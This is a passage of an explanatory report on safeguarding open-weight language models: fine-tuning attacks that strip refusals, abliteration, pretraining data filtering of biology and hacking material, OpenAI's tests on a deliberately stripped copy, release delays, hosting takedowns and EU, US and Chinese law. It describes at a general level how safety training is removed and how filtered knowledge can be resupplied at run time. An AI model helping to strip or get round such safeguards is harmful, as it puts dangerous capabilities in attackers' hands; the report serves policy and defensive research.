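In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap between developers' results and independent tests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so they doubt that this kind of resistance can yet be a meaningful barrier.

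The defender is at a disadvantage because a defence has to hold against every variation of an attack that someone might think of, while an attacker can try as many as they like in private and needs only one to work. Most defences also suppress knowledge without removing it from the weights, much as ordinary safety training does, leaving it there for an attacker to recover.

### Leaving the knowledge out

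Removing safety training can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could be misused. A program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler filter used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

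The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biology questions related to weapons, they scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text on that subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best models protected by other methods. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

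Even ten thousand steps cost only roughly $70, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors at $2 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text would be a bigger obstacle than the computing. They used a ready-made collection of more than 24,000 documents, from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Somebody who wanted truly dangerous material would have to find and recognise it, which takes some of the expertise they were hoping to get from the model. It is unknown how much this would slow down a serious attacker.

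The main weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing information while the model is running. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert to answer but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

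This is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because a scaffold can give an agent a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could find the same information by searching without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but an agent can also read hundreds of papers and combine them, which most people can't do. However, a model that knows nothing about a subject may be bad at searching for it, as human beginners are. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

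The experiment also does not show whether filtering works at the scale of today's leading models. The unfiltered model answered only about half of the standard biology questions correctly, and the researchers did not train any of the models to act as agents. A more capable model might use the harmless science that remains to work out some of what the filter removed.

It is also easy to filter out too little or too much. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's larger open-weight model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, even though OpenAI had halved several biology datasets for the open model. Half of a dataset may be enough to learn from. Strict filters, on the other hand, discard useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear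 in otherwise harmless documents, and explores filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents.

### Why hacking is harder to leave out

In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of that size, and said it had tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

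Without the cut, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The cut reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The remaining improvement presumably came from training in programming and other skills that Moonshot wanted the model to have. The filtered model failed twice as often (19% instead of 9.5%), which could matter in an attack with many stages. But an attacker choosing between the two Kimi models would get far more hacking ability from the new one, even with the cut.

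The removal also came late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If so, the removal could only have affected what the model learned after pre-training, leaving everything K3's base had already learned about hacking. Deep Ignorance trained its models from scratch, so the two cases don't give a clean comparison between biology and hacking. Filtering hacking material out of pre-training might work better than Moonshot's figures suggest. The model's score after fine-tuning on hacking tasks would be more useful than the 81% figure.

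Even so, dangerous knowledge is probably easier to remove in biology than in hacking. Dangerous biology includes many specific facts, which come from a small share of all documents. Finding and fixing flaws in programs both mostly require understanding programs, so a developer who removed everything that helps with hacking would end up with a poor programming model, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Z.ai seems to have run into this problem with GLM-5.3. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), Z.ai explains in its description of the model, under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", that these skills grew faster than expected.

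Filtering also handles tendencies badly. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two experiments in which other researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some acquaintance with harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably, whereas it can't state a precise fact that it never learned. Complying with a harmful request is also a tendency, and it takes no special knowledge. Filtering therefore can't make a model refuse to be a hostile agent, and can at best leave it without some of the knowledge such an agent would need.

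### Testing a stripped copy before release

A developer can find out what stripping safety training would reveal by doing it before release. OpenAI did this in 2025, before it published its two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes two ways the researchers altered the larger one. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 practice challenges. They wanted to imitate a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

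On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have revealed nothing about the model's ability to answer these questions.

The altered model did not reach expert level at spotting errors in laboratory procedures. In biology, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, by one point on one internal test and lost on the others. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but on most tests an existing one already matched or came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. The extra training barely helped with hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

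Under OpenAI's policy, a model poses a "High" level of risk in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. Its internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either subject. The company then released the weights.

Such a test can still miss things. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffold simple. They also didn't try putting back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Many failures in the hacking tests were general, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and a better scaffold might fix some of them. A scaffold can make a large difference, as it did for GLM-5.3-Flash. People will also keep inventing better methods for years after a release.

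The researchers point out a further problem with comparing a new model to existing open ones. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the risk grows to a level that nobody would have approved in a single step. OpenAI therefore also looked at the absolute level of risk.

Few other developers report doing anything similar. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues later read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only OpenAI's described tests on altered copies, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't rely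 on unpublished tests.

### Delays and trusted access

A developer worried about a model can delay publishing it or give defenders access first. Z.ai did both with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safety work. Trusted partners could use it in the meantime, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. It published the weights on 28 August, later than originally planned.

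A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher and lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

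Only the last of these is part of the weights, and abliteration removed the trained refusals in all fifty of Anthropic's tests. The two weeks therefore did little to make the downloaded model safer. They gave defenders some time, but writing and distributing patches for widely used software often takes longer.

Anthropic gave defenders much longer: more than four months, from the limited release of Mythos Preview in April until GLM-5.3's weights came out. Fasano and colleagues describe the limited release as a head start. Trusted access works well when the partners maintain important software, because everyone who installs their fixes benefits. But it leaves out defenders the developer doesn't know about, and the head start lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model. Anthropic could not control when Z.ai would do so.

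Some researchers have looked for options between closed and open weights. A developer could keep a few of the model's layers on its own servers and publish the rest, so that nobody could run the complete model without its help. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, at least in the small models tested so far. They also warn that sending data back and forth for every token makes the model slow. Another idea is to publish encrypted weights and have the developer encrypt each user's input. Existing tools can handle this only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times more.

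### What hosting sites can do

Hosting sites are the last place where anyone can easily limit the spread of a model stripped of its safety training. But when Hugging Face took down the version of GLM-5.3 marketed for attacks, it left up other stripped models from the same uploader. If it removed that version because of the marketing, an uploader could keep the same weights online by not mentioning attacks in the description.

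A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade but much harder to enforce. Someone would have to test each upload, and there are thousands of stripped models among millions of others. Casper and colleagues note that sites already struggle to find models that break their rules. Software that identifies which model another was made from could help, since a site could then look for altered copies of the few models with dangerous skills. But current methods would need millions of comparisons to cover all of Hugging Face, and they don't handle models made by merging several others.

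Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights. But fine-tuning or compressing a model can erase many of these marks, and people routinely do both for innocent reasons.

### Legal duties in the EU, the US and China

The European Union has the most specific law. Its AI Act exempts developers of openly licensed general-purpose models from some paperwork. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They also apply to foreign companies, including Chinese ones, that put their models on the European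 market.

A person who strips a model's safety training probably takes on none of these duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. The person may still break criminal law if they use the stripped model for an attack.

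The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test open-weight models before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but it doesn't forbid them to publish weights. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that negligence law might already apply. Developers must take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and a developer whose model is easy to adapt for serious crime might fail that standard. But a victim who sued would have to show which model the attacker had used, which investigators usually can't determine.

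China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep illegal content out of their services, and many must also register their algorithms with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The rules don't apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. Companies like Z.ai must comply because they run public services, but these duties mainly concern what the services show users and don't directly address what someone abroad might do with a downloaded model.

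### The case for and against open release

Much of what researchers know about removing refusals comes from studying open-weight models. Outside researchers could not have found the refusal direction in a closed model or tested whether TAR works. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. Open weights also let a hospital or law firm use AI without sending its records to another company, and they help defenders whose requests closed models refuse. They give customers an alternative if a provider raises its prices or shuts down a model. If a few companies controlled all the capable models, they would have a great deal of power over everyone who depends on those models.

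The case for restriction starts from the fact that users can remove a model's safeguards after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. It also rests partly on harm that has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Both arguments are sound, and which is stronger depends on the model. Restricting a model that adds little to what people can already download would sacrifice the benefits of openness and prevent almost no harm. Restriction would be justified for a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, because the benefits of research access wouldn't make up for a pandemic. The choice is harder for hacking models like GLM-5.3. Filtering can't yet remove most of their dangerous ability, but defenders want that same ability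 and can use it to fix flaws if they get it early enough. A delay of several months between trusted access and full release would preserve most of the benefits of openness, though the developer would lose some sales.

Developers have little commercial reason to accept even that burden. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies gain little from researching strong safeguards for open weights, because the results are uncertain and any safeguard will hold only up to a point. A company that delays its model for safety also risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't. A law requiring developers to test stripped copies of their models, and to delay release when the results are bad, would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered. But it would need to cover both American and Chinese developers, because users can download a model from either country.
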